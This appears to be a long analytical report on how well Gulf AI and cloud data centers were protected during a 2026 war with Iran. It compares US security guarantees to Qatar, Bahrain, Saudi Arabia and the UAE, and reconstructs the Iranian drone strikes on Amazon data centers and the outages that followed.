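A defender may not be able to tell whether an intruder plans to spy or to destroy data. The hackers who attacked Albania spent 14 months reading email, as spies would, and then started erasing data. An operator that finds an intruder in its network therefore has to assume that the intruder will destroy data. It may also have less time than Albania had. In early 2026, the Emirati security firm Help AG saw some attackers cause damage less than 40 hours after getting in, according to *From missiles to malware* (Hancock, 2026).

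### Iranian hacking in the Gulf in 2026

Most of the public figures on cyberattacks against the UAE come from one official, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, head of the government's Cyber Security Council. He said that daily attacks had risen from about 200,000 before the war to about 600,000 by April, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran ‘weaponises ChatGPT’ as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000* (2026). In September he told Dubai Eye 103.8 (2026) that attacks averaged 600,000 to 800,000 a day, but did not say how many were Iran's. The National's *Iran's IRGC behind 'many' cyber attacks on UAE, says security chief* (2026) reports that he attributed "many" to Iran.

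These totals are a poor measure of the danger because they count minor attacks together with attempts to wipe a network, and one successful wiper would matter more than a million failed attacks. Al Kuwaiti's assurances are also hard to interpret. In April he called Emirati cyberspace "100 per cent secure" while warning that some attacks had been sophisticated enough to reach backup systems.

His more specific claims are more worrying. In November, according to *UAE uncovers 40 terrorist groups as hackers target homes and critical infrastructure* (Ali, 2026), he said that attackers had tried to use wipers against electricity and water networks, desalination plants, schools and health care, and that the UAE had stopped them. He named Iran and networks linked to the Revolutionary Guards as the main culprits. A successful attack on the electricity network could shut down even a data center with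 perfect security of its own, at least once its backup fuel ran out.

The best-documented Iranian campaign against cloud computing in the Gulf targeted customers. In three waves in March, hackers tried common passwords on large numbers of Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 300 organizations in Israel and over 25 in the UAE, according to *Iran-nexus Password Spray Campaign Targeting Cloud Environments* (2026) by Check Point, an Israeli security company. Check Point has moderate confidence that the hackers were Iranian. Breaking into a customer's email this way does not give hackers control of Microsoft's data centers.

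Other claims are weaker. On April 12 Handala said it had destroyed six petabytes of data at three Dubai government bodies, including the courts and the land registry, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran-linked hackers claim major cyberattack on Dubai government infrastructure* (2026). Groups like this want publicity, and The National (2026) reported that month that many claims of break-ins across the Gulf were unverified. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran-Linked Cyber Group Targets AWS Data Centre in Bahrain* describes a cyberattack on Amazon but gives no source, date or account of damage, so it is poor evidence that the attack happened.

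There is no publicly confirmed case from 2026 of Iranian hackers breaching a company that runs cloud or AI data centers in the Gulf. They may have tried and failed, or succeeded without anyone announcing it. Hancock notes that many cyber insurance policies exclude or limit cover for acts of war and state-sponsored attacks, so operators have a financial reason not to blame Iran. But a government would find it hard to retaliate for something the operator called a technical fault.

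Iran may also have had less need to hack the data centers because it could hit them with drones. Its hackers seem to have been helping with that kind of attack. Check Point Research reported that groups linked to Iran tried to break into internet-connected cameras in the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait from the first hours of the war. It thinks Iran probably used hacked cameras in its 2025 war with Israel to correct its aim or check what its missiles had hit. A hacked camera near a data center could be used the same way.

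## What the United States has promised the states that host AI compute

Unlike Albania, the Gulf states have no mutual defense treaty with the United States. Since 2023, Washington has given Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia a mix of agreements and designations, and in Qatar's case a presidential order. A few words in each determine whether it covers a data center.

### The Qatar order

Qatar has the most strongly worded US promise, an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2025. Three weeks earlier, Israel had bombed a meeting of Hamas officials in Doha, the Qatari capital, killing six people but not the officials it was targeting. Qatar suspended its mediation between Israel and Hamas and asked Washington for an assurance that Israel would not attack again. The order doesn't name an attacker, so it applies to Israel as much as to Iran.

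The White House's *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* requires the United States to regard "any armed attack on the territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" of Qatar as a threat to U.S. peace and security. The United States must respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", which can be diplomatic, economic or, if necessary, military. The Pentagon must also maintain joint plans with Qatar for a quick response, and Qatar promises nothing in return for these commitments.

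A drone strike on a private data center in Qatar would fall within these words if it was grave enough to count as an armed attack, because the building stands on Qatari territory, whoever owns it. The phrase "critical infrastructure", which the order doesn't define, therefore adds less than it appears to. The phrase could matter for an attack on a subsea cable outside Qatari waters, or for a cyberattack that shut down a power plant, though governments have been vague about when a cyberattack is an armed attack.

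The word "appropriate" weakens the commitment because the president decides which measures are appropriate. If an order like the one covering Qatar had applied to Saudi Arabia in 2019, the sanctions and extra troops that followed the Abqaiq attack would have satisfied it. The measures are also meant to defend the "interests" of the United States and Qatar, and a president could argue that a ceasefire served those interests better than an air strike.

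Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump’s Order Pledging to Defend Qatar’s Security* compares the order's commitments to those in American mutual defense treaties, and objects that Congress had no formal part in making them. In 1969 the Senate resolved that a promise to help a foreign country with American forces required a treaty, a statute or a resolution of both houses. But the resolution only expressed the Senate's opinion, and few senators complained when Trump ignored it.

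Trump's guarantee to Qatar is an executive order, an instruction to his own government that he or the next president can cancel with another order, without asking Congress or giving Qatar notice. CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* describes the guarantee as unprecedented for an Arab country and easy to reverse.

The promise arguably binds the United States anyway. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly declaring an end to its nuclear tests in the Pacific. Just Security notes that the repeated "shall" in the Qatar order could indicate a similar intention to be bound. However, the order also contains the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable at law. Lawyers include that clause to prevent lawsuits against the government in American courts, but it is hardly evidence that Trump meant to take on an international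 obligation.

Revocation is probably a smaller risk than a weak response. Any president who wants to keep using Al Udeid, the largest American base in the region, has a reason to leave the order in place, but he could still answer an attack on Qatar with only a statement and some sanctions. A Senate debate would have put dozens of senators on record in favor of defending Qatar, and some of them would have criticized a president who did nothing. Trump's order does little to tie his successors' hands, in Fearon's sense, and only slightly more to tie his own.

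### Bahrain's right to a meeting

Bahrain's agreement with the United States, signed in September 2023, is easier to keep because it mostly requires the parties to meet. If one party faces external aggression or the threat of it, all of them must "immediately meet at the most senior levels" and work out a response. The *Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) allows economic, military or political responses, "as decided upon by the Parties", so they could comply by meeting and deciding on a joint statement.

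A threat is enough to trigger the Bahrain agreement, whereas the Qatar order requires an actual attack. If Iran published a list of data centers in Bahrain that it planned to hit, Bahrain could call for a meeting before any attack. The agreement lists sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity as the things it protects, but not infrastructure. But a drone that hits an Amazon building in Bahrain has violated Bahraini airspace, so the owner's nationality shouldn't matter here either. A separate article on digital networks only commits the parties to cooperate on things like security standards and supply chains.

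*The United States and Bahrain Sign Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (2024) records that the Biden administration called its security agreement with Bahrain binding but not a treaty. The administration therefore notified Congress but did not need a Senate vote. AGSIW's *Bahrain Sets the Pace for Enhanced Gulf Security Cooperation* notes that the drafters came as close as they could to a NATO-style guarantee without including one. Britain joined the agreement in June 2025 and publishes the same document in its official treaty series.

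The parties can't take a dispute about the Bahrain agreement to any court. They also can't leave until it has been in force for five years, in late 2028 at the earliest, and then only with six months' notice. A president would therefore find it harder to withdraw from the promise to Bahrain than from the one to Qatar, but would have less reason to try.

### Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Saudi and American officials expected Saudi Arabia to get a guarantee like Qatar's when the crown prince visited Washington in November 2025. He received a Strategic Defense Agreement instead. According to the White House's fact sheet, the agreement makes it easier for American defense firms to work in the kingdom, brings in Saudi money to offset American costs, and affirms that the kingdom sees the United States as its main strategic partner. The fact sheet also claims that the agreement strengthens deterrence,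 but lists no event that would oblige the United States to act.

On the same visit, Trump approved the future sale of F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia and said he would make it a major non-NATO ally. That status gives a country easier access to American weapons and training but does not commit the United States to defend it. The AI memorandum from that visit gives Saudi Arabia access to American AI systems. Like the Abu Dhabi terms, it covers protecting the technology from foreign influence, not from missiles.

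The UAE Embassy's *UAE-US Security Relationship* lists two defense cooperation agreements. The first, from 1994, provided for joint exercises, stored American equipment and arms transfers, and an updated agreement took effect in May 2019. Trump recognized the UAE as a major security partner in 2021, and Joe Biden designated it a major defense partner in 2024, a title held by only one other country, India. The text of the 1994 agreement is classified and may go further than the embassy's summary, but Emirati officials asked for clear written commitments in 2022, so they probably did not already have them.

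In May 2025, during the visit on which Trump unveiled the AI campus, the US and UAE defense ministries signed a letter of intent for a "comprehensive" defense partnership. Breaking Defense's *US and UAE ink agreement formalizing major defense partnership* (2025) quotes it as a commitment to develop "a structured roadmap" for cooperation. The Pentagon also paired the UAE with the Texas National Guard to work on integrated air and missile defense, cybersecurity and planning, according to the National Guard Bureau's *Texas Guard Pairs with United Arab Emirates in State Partnership Program* (2025). This may prove useful, because better air defense helps protect a data center in Abu Dhabi regardless of what Washington would do after a strike. But the letter of intent does not promise a US response, and the announced terms do not specify any attack that would trigger action.

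So the country with the largest planned AI campus outside the United States has some of the weakest wording in the Gulf.

### NATO, Japan and South Korea

American companies are also planning AI data centers in countries that the United States is bound by treaty to defend. In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a 230-megawatt site near Narvik, in the country's far north. The British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker were to own it, and OpenAI was to be a customer. The same summer, Amazon and the South Korean group SK announced a roughly 100-megawatt AI data center in Ulsan.

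If Russia fired a missile at a data center in Narvik, it would be attacking Norwegian territory. Article 5 of the NATO treaty applies to armed attacks on members in Europe or North America, with no exception for buildings that have foreign owners or tenants. The American treaty with Japan covers armed attacks in territories under Japanese administration, and the one with South Korea covers territory under South Korean control. A private data center in any of these countries is therefore covered because of its location, regardless of who owns the chips.

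None of the treaties specifies a military response. Each NATO member promises to take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". In the treaties with Japan and South Korea, each side declares that it would "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with its constitutional processes. European governments had wanted a firmer commitment from NATO. In the 1948 Brussels Treaty, five of them had promised each other all the military and other help in their power. American senators would not accept an automatic commitment, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

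Article 5 of the NATO treaty commits each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary," which need not be a counterattack. When NATO invoked the article after September 11, 2001, the allies' first contributions included radar aircraft to patrol American skies. Sending them honored the treaty.

| Host state | Document | Trigger | What the United States must do | Senate approval | Private data center covered? |
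|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Executive order, 2025 | Armed attack on territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure | Take "lawful and appropriate measures" | No | Yes |
| Bahrain | Agreement, 2023 | External aggression or the threat of it | Meet at once and decide on a response | No | Probably |
| Saudi Arabia | Defense agreement, 2025 | None in the White House summary | No duty to defend in the summary | No | Not in the summary |
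| UAE | Partner status and letter of intent | None in the announced terms | Develop a plan for cooperation | No | Not in the announced terms |
| Norway | NATO treaty, 1949 | Armed attack on a member in Europe or North America | Take the action it "deems necessary" | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Treaty, 1960 | Armed attack in territory Japan administers | "Act to meet the common danger" | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Treaty, 1953 | Armed attack in the Pacific on territory South Korea controls | "Act to meet the common danger" | Yes | Yes |

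Read literally, the Qatar order is at least as demanding as the NATO treaty. It omits the phrase "as it deems necessary" and the usual reference to constitutional processes. But the wording alone does not make Qatar as safe as Norway. Attackers take the older treaties seriously because they have other backing, including decades of joint planning, Senate votes and, in Japan and South Korea, tens of thousands of American troops. A president can also abandon the commitment to Qatar more easily than the one to NATO, since a 2023 law bars him from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress.

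Qatar also hosts American troops, but an attack on their base has already failed to trigger American retaliation. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in response to American strikes on its nuclear sites. Iran gave advance notice, and the missiles killed nobody. Trump thanked Iran for the warning and moved on to a ceasefire.

### What happened when Iran attacked

When the war began in February 2026, Iran fired at all four Gulf states that held some kind of American assurance. By March 18, it had fired about 2,040 missiles and drones at the UAE, at least 470 at Saudi Arabia, 370 at Bahrain and 290 at Qatar, according to published counts. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, wrote on March 17 that Iran had fired far more at his country than at any other (Al Otaiba (2026), in *Letter from Ambassador Al Otaiba to the Business Community*).

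By these totals, Iran launched the fewest weapons at Qatar, which had the strongest promise, followed by Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, and the UAE, which was targeted with by far the most. This is roughly the order one would expect if the promises had deterred Iran, but it does not show that they did.

I don't think the totals show that, because the order falls apart once one sets aside the drones, which are cheap.

 

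Qatar received 203 missiles, compared with 132 in Bahrain and 38 counted in Saudi Arabia. Iran also had other reasons to concentrate on the UAE, which is close, has many commercial targets and is on good terms with Israel. Four countries are too few to separate the effect of a US promise from their other differences.

It is just as hard to say whether Washington kept its promise to Qatar. The order required it to take appropriate measures against an attacker, but American aircraft were already bombing Iran when the first missile reached Qatar, so nobody can tell which of the later strikes, if any, were made on Qatar's behalf. The attacks on Qatar resulted from the American war, which the United States started without consulting its Gulf allies, as *The Mecca Pact and the Limits of American Guarantees* (Coşkun and Hamzawy, 2026) points out. The order and the Bahrain agreement both deal with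 what happens after an attack, and neither requires Washington to consult its partners before doing something likely to get them attacked.

Bahrain used its agreement on March 5, five days after the war began, to hold "extraordinary consultations" with the United States and Britain under Article II, according to a statement by the Kingdom of Bahrain (2026). Its national security adviser, Shaikh Nasser bin Hamad Al Khalifa, spoke with the head of US Central Command and the chief of Britain's armed forces, though "the most senior levels" might have suggested presidents and prime ministers. The three sides reaffirmed their commitment to face external aggression together. The statement announced no new deployment or penalty for Iran and did not mention data centers.

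The war was the first test of Saudi Arabia's new partnership with the United States. Saudi Arabia had wanted closer ties mainly because it feared a war with Iran, according to CSIS's *How the Iran War Weighs on the U.S.-Saudi Partnership*, but when the war came it was unsure of American aims and of whether the United States would protect it. Gulf governments had not asked for the war, but after more than two weeks of Iranian attacks they were urging Washington to keep fighting until it had seriously weakened Iran's forces, because they would still be living next to Iran afterwards.

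The autumn was a clearer test of whether the United States would act for Saudi Arabia's sake, because this time the attackers were the Houthis. They launched an offensive in September to take parts of Yemen's Red Sea coast, then fired missiles and drones deep into Saudi Arabia. According to MEI's *Saudi Arabia* (2026), they hit Riyadh's airport and the headquarters of Aramco, the country's most important company. Coşkun and Hamzawy write that the Trump administration refused to intervene. The refusal broke no promise in the White House's summary of the 2025 agreement, but it showed Saudi leaders how little they had gained from it ten months after signing.

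### American steps since March

In July 2026 the United States announced that it would move the UAE into A5, a more trusted group of countries for export controls that includes most NATO members, Japan and South Korea. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, Al Otaiba (2026) welcomed the decision as a sign of trust and described the UAE as one of the most steadfast American allies. The decision groups the UAE with countries that the United States has treaties to defend, but only for buying American technology, and it does not commit the United States to defend the UAE. On August 31, the UAE Embassy (2026) condemned another Iranian attack on the country.

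In October the United States approved selling the UAE $1 billion of precision guidance systems for rockets, according to CNA's *US approves $1 billion arms sale to UAE* (2026). Weapons like these affect deterrence differently from a promise because the UAE can use them without waiting for a decision from Washington and will keep them under the next president. But if Washington offers nothing else, Iran may conclude that the United States expects the UAE to defend itself.

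In August, shortly after Saudi Arabia signed a pact with Turkey and Pakistan, reports also emerged that the United States planned to reduce its military presence in the Gulf, according to *The Saudi-Turkish-Pakistani Mecca Agreement* (2026) from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute.

### Pakistan and Turkey

Saudi Arabia had begun looking for other protectors before the war. It signed a mutual defense agreement with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025, about a week after Israel bombed Doha. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the agreement treats aggression against either country as an attack on both.

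On August 7, 2026, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Turkey signed a joint defense agreement in Mecca. Any armed attack on one of them "shall be regarded as an attack against them all", according to the joint statement in Breaking Defense's *Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Pakistan ink joint defense agreement* (2026). This wording is close to the first half of NATO's Article 5, but the statement omits the second half, which covers what each member must then do. PISM noted two weeks later that the governments had not published the agreement itself. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that it replaced no existing agreements, according to PBS's *Pakistan says new defense pact with Saudi Arabia and Turkey* (2026). Turkey therefore remains in NATO, and Saudi Arabia keeps any US commitments it has.

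By its wording, the Mecca pact should cover an AI data center in Riyadh, because Turkey and Pakistan would have to regard an attack on Saudi Arabia as an attack on themselves. It is less clear how they would respond. When the Houthis attacked that autumn, Turkey offered air defense systems and similar help but stayed out of offensive operations, according to Coşkun and Hamzawy. PISM thought it very unlikely that either Turkey or Pakistan would openly join the war between the United States and Iran.

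Both countries also want to be able to talk to Iran. Pakistan mediated the June memorandum, and on October 26 its army chief went to Tehran with Turkey's intelligence chief and the Saudi defense minister to meet Iran's president. Pakistan would lose its usefulness as a mediator if it attacked Iran. But Iran may hesitate to attack Saudi Arabia while Saudi Arabia's friends are arranging Iran's peace talks, and that could protect Saudi Arabia better than a threat nobody expects Pakistan to carry out.

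A Turkish air defense battery would probably do more to protect a data center in Riyadh than the text of the pact, because it lowers the chance that a drone gets through even if Turkey never fires at Yemen or Iran. But the battery has to be near the data center, and Saudi Arabia is a large country with many other sites to protect.

The New Lines Institute's *Implications of the Iran War for U.S.-Saudi Relations* argues that the United States is still the only viable partner for defending Saudi Arabia against Iran, even as the Saudis look for others. That seems right, at least for punishing Iran after an attack. Pakistan and Turkey have large armed forces but have shown no wish to use them against Iran. Freer (2026), in *In America First era, Persian Gulf states beef up security*, likewise sees the Gulf states as hedging rather than abandoning Washington, and dates the hedging to at least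 2019, when the United States did little in response to the attack on the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq.

### The Gulf states and France

The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which include all the countries discussed here, have had a joint defense agreement since 2000 that also treats an attack on one as an attack on all. The agreement is least useful in a war like the one in 2026, when Iran fired at every member within weeks, because a country running short of interceptors can't easily lend any to its neighbor.

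The members have also quarreled for much of the past decade. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain blockaded Qatar from 2017 to 2021, and a serious dispute between Saudi Arabia and the UAE became public in December 2025. Freer thinks the members increasingly see the need to work together. She cites the GCC's joint condemnation of the Houthi attacks and an early October visit to the Saudi crown prince by the UAE's vice president, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, which was the highest-level meeting since the dispute began.

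Saudi Arabia also launched a 15-country naval alliance for the Red Sea on August 13. Langlois (2026), in *Saudi Arabia’s New Maritime Coalition Is a Warning for the U.S*, doubts that the alliance can fully stop the Houthis from disrupting shipping, but welcomes it because he thinks the region should be responsible for its own security. The cables that link Gulf data centers to Europe run through the same waters, so even partial success would help the data centers.

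The UAE has fewer potential security partners than Saudi Arabia. It is not a party to the Mecca pact, and PISM counts it among the states that stand to lose influence if the pact grows. Pakistan signed a separate agreement with Kuwait in August. The UAE has turned to France, which has had a military base in Abu Dhabi since 2009.

In October 2026 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a strategic defense partnership. Global Arab Network's *UAE and France Formalize Strategic Defense Partnership Framework* (2026) describes plans to hold joint exercises, share technical knowledge and make it easier for the two countries' forces to work together. These plans don't oblige France to retaliate for an attack on a data center. But France bases fighter jets at Al Dhafra, close to the Stargate UAE site, and their pilots have good reason to shoot down a drone heading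 toward the area before anyone can tell whether its target is the base or the data center.

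## The drone strikes on Amazon data centers in March 2026

On March 1, 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A drone that came down nearby damaged a third AWS data center, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

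Among possible attacks on data centers, this one was a good candidate for a separate American response. The drones hit one of America's largest companies, Bahrain had a security agreement with the United States, the UAE was a "major defense partner", and few people doubted who had sent the drones.

### What Amazon reported

Most of what the public knows about the damage comes from the status page where AWS reports outages. Amazon said "objects" struck a UAE data center at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (4:30 p.m. in the UAE) and caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The data company Snowflake, which runs its service on AWS, logged the start of its own outage at almost the same time, according to Snowflake's *AWS* (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defense think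 tank RUSI, puts the strikes before sunrise, possibly because of a time zone mix-up.

Amazon did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, as The Stack noted. Its March 2 notice said drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Amazon had reported problems in a single Bahrain zone on its status page earlier that day, according to IsDown's *Increased Connectivity Issues and API Error Rates* (2026).

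CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* cites a Business Insider report that one of two Dubai data centers, known as DXB61, shut down after an "indirect impact" that caused a small fire. This seems to conflict with Amazon's account of two direct hits, unless DXB61 was not one of the two buildings Amazon meant. RUSI identifies the weapons used in the UAE as Shaheds, Iran's cheap one-way attack drones. Amazon has not said how many there were.

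### How a fire became an outage

Amazon listed structural damage, interrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from putting out fires. The power failed partly because the fire department shut off both the main supply and the backup generators while fighting the fire, and Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn them back on. Backup generators can't keep a data center running if the emergency services order them shut off.

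The power loss shut down the virtual servers, their attached disks and the databases in that zone, according to Cyber Security News. Water then damaged equipment that the fire might have spared. In another Dubai data center, DXB62, the water rose to more than an inch, and the strikes knocked out over a dozen racks of Amazon's rental servers along with other racks, Business Insider reported. Staff had to evacuate. The early count of racks probably understates the damage, because Amazon later gave up on recovering any data held only in one of the UAE zones.

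By the next morning Amazon expected the recovery to take at least a day. It had to repair the building, the cooling and the power supply, coordinate with local authorities, and keep its staff safe. Keeping staff safe is much harder during a war than after an ordinary fire, because engineers may be working in a building that the enemy has already shown it can hit.

### Why losing two zones was too much

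AWS divides its cloud into regions and each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network. The UAE region has three zones. A customer who spreads an application across them should be able to keep it running if one fails, but in March two failed at once.

If one of three equally busy zones fails, each of the other two has to do 50% more work. If two fail, the last has to do three times its usual work. Cloudways, a web-hosting company, told its customers on March 2 that the "massive load on the remaining zone" was causing widespread disruption, according to Pingoru's *Cloudways incident* (2026). Cloudways's backups were in the same region, so the outage affected them too.

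Many databases keep three copies of each record in different places and accept a change only when two copies have confirmed it, so they can work with one copy missing but not with two. Amazon said that the third UAE zone was operating normally, but that some services there were affected because they depended on the damaged zones.

The design assumes that zones rarely fail together. Suppose that each zone has a 1 percent chance of being down on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are down is then 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent, which is roughly one day in nine years. If instead there is a 1 percent daily chance of an air raid and half of all raids hit two zones, two zones would fail together about once every 200 days. These numbers are invented, but they show why separate power lines and cooling systems do little against an attacker who can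 hit several zones on the same day.

In September, Amazon acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as quoted in CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*.

A second region offers better protection, but only if the attacker can't reach it. The software company Kong spent March 2 moving its Middle East service to the two healthy zones in Bahrain, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). By April the whole Bahrain region was offline too, so any customer that had moved there and stayed would have had to move again.

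### What failed, and for how long

Amazon's status page soon listed at least 25 services as disrupted and 34 as degraded. They included EC2 (virtual servers), S3 (file storage) and the databases DynamoDB and RDS. The large Emirati banks Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported disruptions, as did the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan. Careem, which many residents use for taxis and food deliveries, went down, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

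By March 3, customers could save new files in S3 and read them back, but access to files from before the strikes was still unreliable, according to IsDown (2026). Some of the AWS tools that customers needed to move their data elsewhere were also impaired. Amazon prioritized repairing those tools, according to its updates in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026).

On April 30, two months after the strikes, Amazon's status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Amazon had also suspended billing in the region, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

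The length of the outage depended heavily on the customer's backups. Companies with a recent backup in Europe could restart there while the UAE sites were still offline. The others had to wait for Amazon, and some never recovered their data.

Customers legally required to keep their data in the country were in the worst position. Amazon advised all customers to move to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific, subject to their "data residency requirements". But those requirements are among the main reasons banks and ministries rent computing in the Gulf. RUSI asks whether national laws are flexible enough to let essential services move abroad in an emergency. A government that wants the benefits of local data centers would do well to settle that question before the next attack, since banks can't wait for a change in the law while their apps are down.

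### Ordinary cloud sites

Amazon's sites were general-purpose cloud data centers, not clusters for training frontier AI models. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*), so both predate the Gulf's giant AI projects. Some customers there may well have been running AI models, but nobody has reported that the strikes stopped a frontier training run or destroyed a frontier model's weights.

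The owner of a training cluster can't spread a single run over three distant zones and keep going when one of them is hit. But the owner could keep copies of the weights abroad, whereas AWS held data for many separate customers, some of whom had stored their only copy in a building that was hit.

The attack on Amazon is therefore good evidence about how fire, water and power cuts affect a data center and how governments react, but much weaker evidence about what a strike on Stargate UAE would do to an AI company.

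### The claims of April and July

On Thursday, April 2, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" an Amazon data center in Bahrain, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed that crews were putting out a fire at a company's facility and blamed "Iranian aggression", according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*.

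The Bahrain region failed completely around the time of the strike that Iran announced. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that the loss of a second zone in April took the region offline. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* says that Amazon's sites there went "hard down" between late March and early April, so part of the failure may have come before that strike. The Guards' claim of a hit is credible, but a fire does not prove destruction, and there is no independent support for their claim to have destroyed the whole site.

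The Guards also said on April 2 that they had targeted an Oracle data center in Dubai, but the evidence for this claim is weaker. An Oracle building in the city was reported to have suffered minor damage, with no injuries, on April 4, when debris from Emirati interceptions was also falling on Dubai. The two reports might describe separate attacks, or Iran might have announced a hit two days before anything happened. The damaged building could also be an office rather than a data center. Customers would have noticed an Oracle cloud outage like Amazon's within minutes, but there seem to be no reports of one.

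On July 21, after the fighting had resumed, the Guards claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain. American, Bahraini and Amazon officials had not responded when Kamiar (2026) reported the claim in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. According to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), Amazon's status page did not confirm the claim the next day, and its latest notice was still the one from April 30.

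| Date (2026) | Target | Iran's account | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Two Amazon sites, UAE | Attacked Amazon for supporting the US military | Amazon: drones struck both directly |
| March 1–2 | Amazon site, Bahrain | Targeted deliberately | Amazon: a drone struck nearby |
| April 2 | Amazon site, Bahrain | "Attacked and destroyed" | Bahrain: a fire at a company's facility |
| April 2 | Oracle data center, Dubai | Targeted | Minor damage to an Oracle building on April 4 |
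| July 21 | Amazon site, Bahrain | Destroyed by cruise missiles | No confirmation |

The July strike, if it happened, had no apparent effect on Amazon's services, because the region had been out of use for months and Amazon had moved its customers elsewhere. Iran would have fired several cruise missiles at a data center that was already off, which would make much more sense if it wanted to be seen hitting an American company than if it wanted to stop the computers.

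### The state of repair

On September 15, Amazon said it could not recover data and resources held only in its Bahrain region or only in the UAE zone mec1-az2. Most customers had already restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. Amazon has not said how many customers permanently lost data or how much they lost.

Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones. In March, it had said that one of them, mec1-az1, was operating normally. By September, Amazon counted mec1-az1 among the affected zones, and it has not publicly explained what changed. Further strikes may have affected the zone, or the zone may have been unable to run properly for long without the equipment it shared with its neighbors.

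Amazon's estimate of the recovery time grew from several hours on March 1 to at least a day on March 2 and several months on April 30. In September it gave no date, but promised an update on the UAE "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027. It does not appear to have announced the reopening of either region since then. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon was again advising customers to move their data to other parts of the world.

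Saudi Aramco restored its oil production 11 days after the attack on Abqaiq. Amazon is a richer company with simpler buildings, so its slower recovery probably has more to do with the war. Nobody attacked Abqaiq again while Aramco was repairing it. Waiting may be sensible for Amazon, because it would have to install expensive new servers in places that Iran has hit and threatened to hit again, and it can serve most of the same customers from Europe in the meantime.

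In April, Iranian state television reported that Amazon had said it would leave the region, according to Asia+'s *Iran announced a strike on Amazon's data center in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon contradicted this in its September notices, where it said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and would support its customers in Bahrain "in the long term". But Amazon could keep a promise to return after the war and still stay away until the war ends.

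### Iran's reasons

Fars, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, said Iran had struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026) reported the statement in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, and Amazon declined to comment on it.

RUSI interprets the strikes mostly as a message to everyone who supports the US military. It thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. Iran's stated reason, taken literally, would mean that it bombed a data center to find out whether American operations suffered, which would be strange.

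The US military uses AWS, and Kahn reports that it ran Anthropic's AI model Claude there for some intelligence work, but this does not mean it used the buildings that Iran hit. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that the Pentagon keeps its more sensitive cloud workloads in US-only facilities, but that the strikes may have affected "contractor and non-operational data". Whether any such use made the data centers lawful targets is a separate question.

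It is also odd that Iran gave this reason for the Bahrain strike, where its drone missed. Iran may have aimed at the data center and fallen short, or aimed at something else nearby and claimed the damage afterwards. The evidence that Iran meant to hit the UAE sites is stronger. Two direct hits on one company's buildings would be an unlikely coincidence if Iran had been aiming elsewhere, and RUSI notes that the drones were easily accurate enough to hit targets of that size.

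Iran had other things to gain. RUSI argues that the strikes damaged the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, used up its air defenses and made ordinary people feel the war when their banking apps stopped working. It adds that American technology companies drive much of the US stock market, so hitting one might hurt Trump. If that was part of the plan, it failed, at least with Amazon, whose prospects investors judge separately from Bahrain's. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which put its annual revenue on course for a record.

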